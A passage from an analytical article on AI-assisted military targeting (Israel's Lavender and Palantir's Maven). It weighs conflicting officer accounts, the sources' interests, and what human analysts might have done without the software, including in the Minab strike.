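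The officers also disagree about dates. In +972's account, the army approved sweeping use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, but one officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Someone may have misremembered, or different units may have followed different rules. The discrepancy doesn't discredit the claim that checks were short, but it makes any estimate of how many people died this way very uncertain.

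Almost everyone who describes these systems has something to gain or lose. The Israeli military faces accusations of serious crimes. Officers who took part in the bombing may find it easier to blame a machine, and some of the Post's sources had opposed Sariel's reorganisation of their unit. Palantir wants to sell Maven, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat its marketing. Statements are most credible when they go against the speaker's interest, as when a defender of Lavender admitted that it made mistakes.

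Even a complete record would not show what human analysts would have done with the same time and intelligence. When Israel expanded its use of AI, it also allowed attacks on low-ranking members of Hamas, reportedly accepted more civilian deaths and demanded more targets each day. Analysts without software might have found fewer people to attack, or might have guessed to meet the demand. The senior officer who admitted to the 20-second checks said he trusted the statistical method more than he would trust a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

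The Minab case has the same difficulty. An analyst without Maven could have found the same wrong entry in the same database. But with fewer targets to finalise, that analyst might have had time to look at a recent satellite image and notice the playground.
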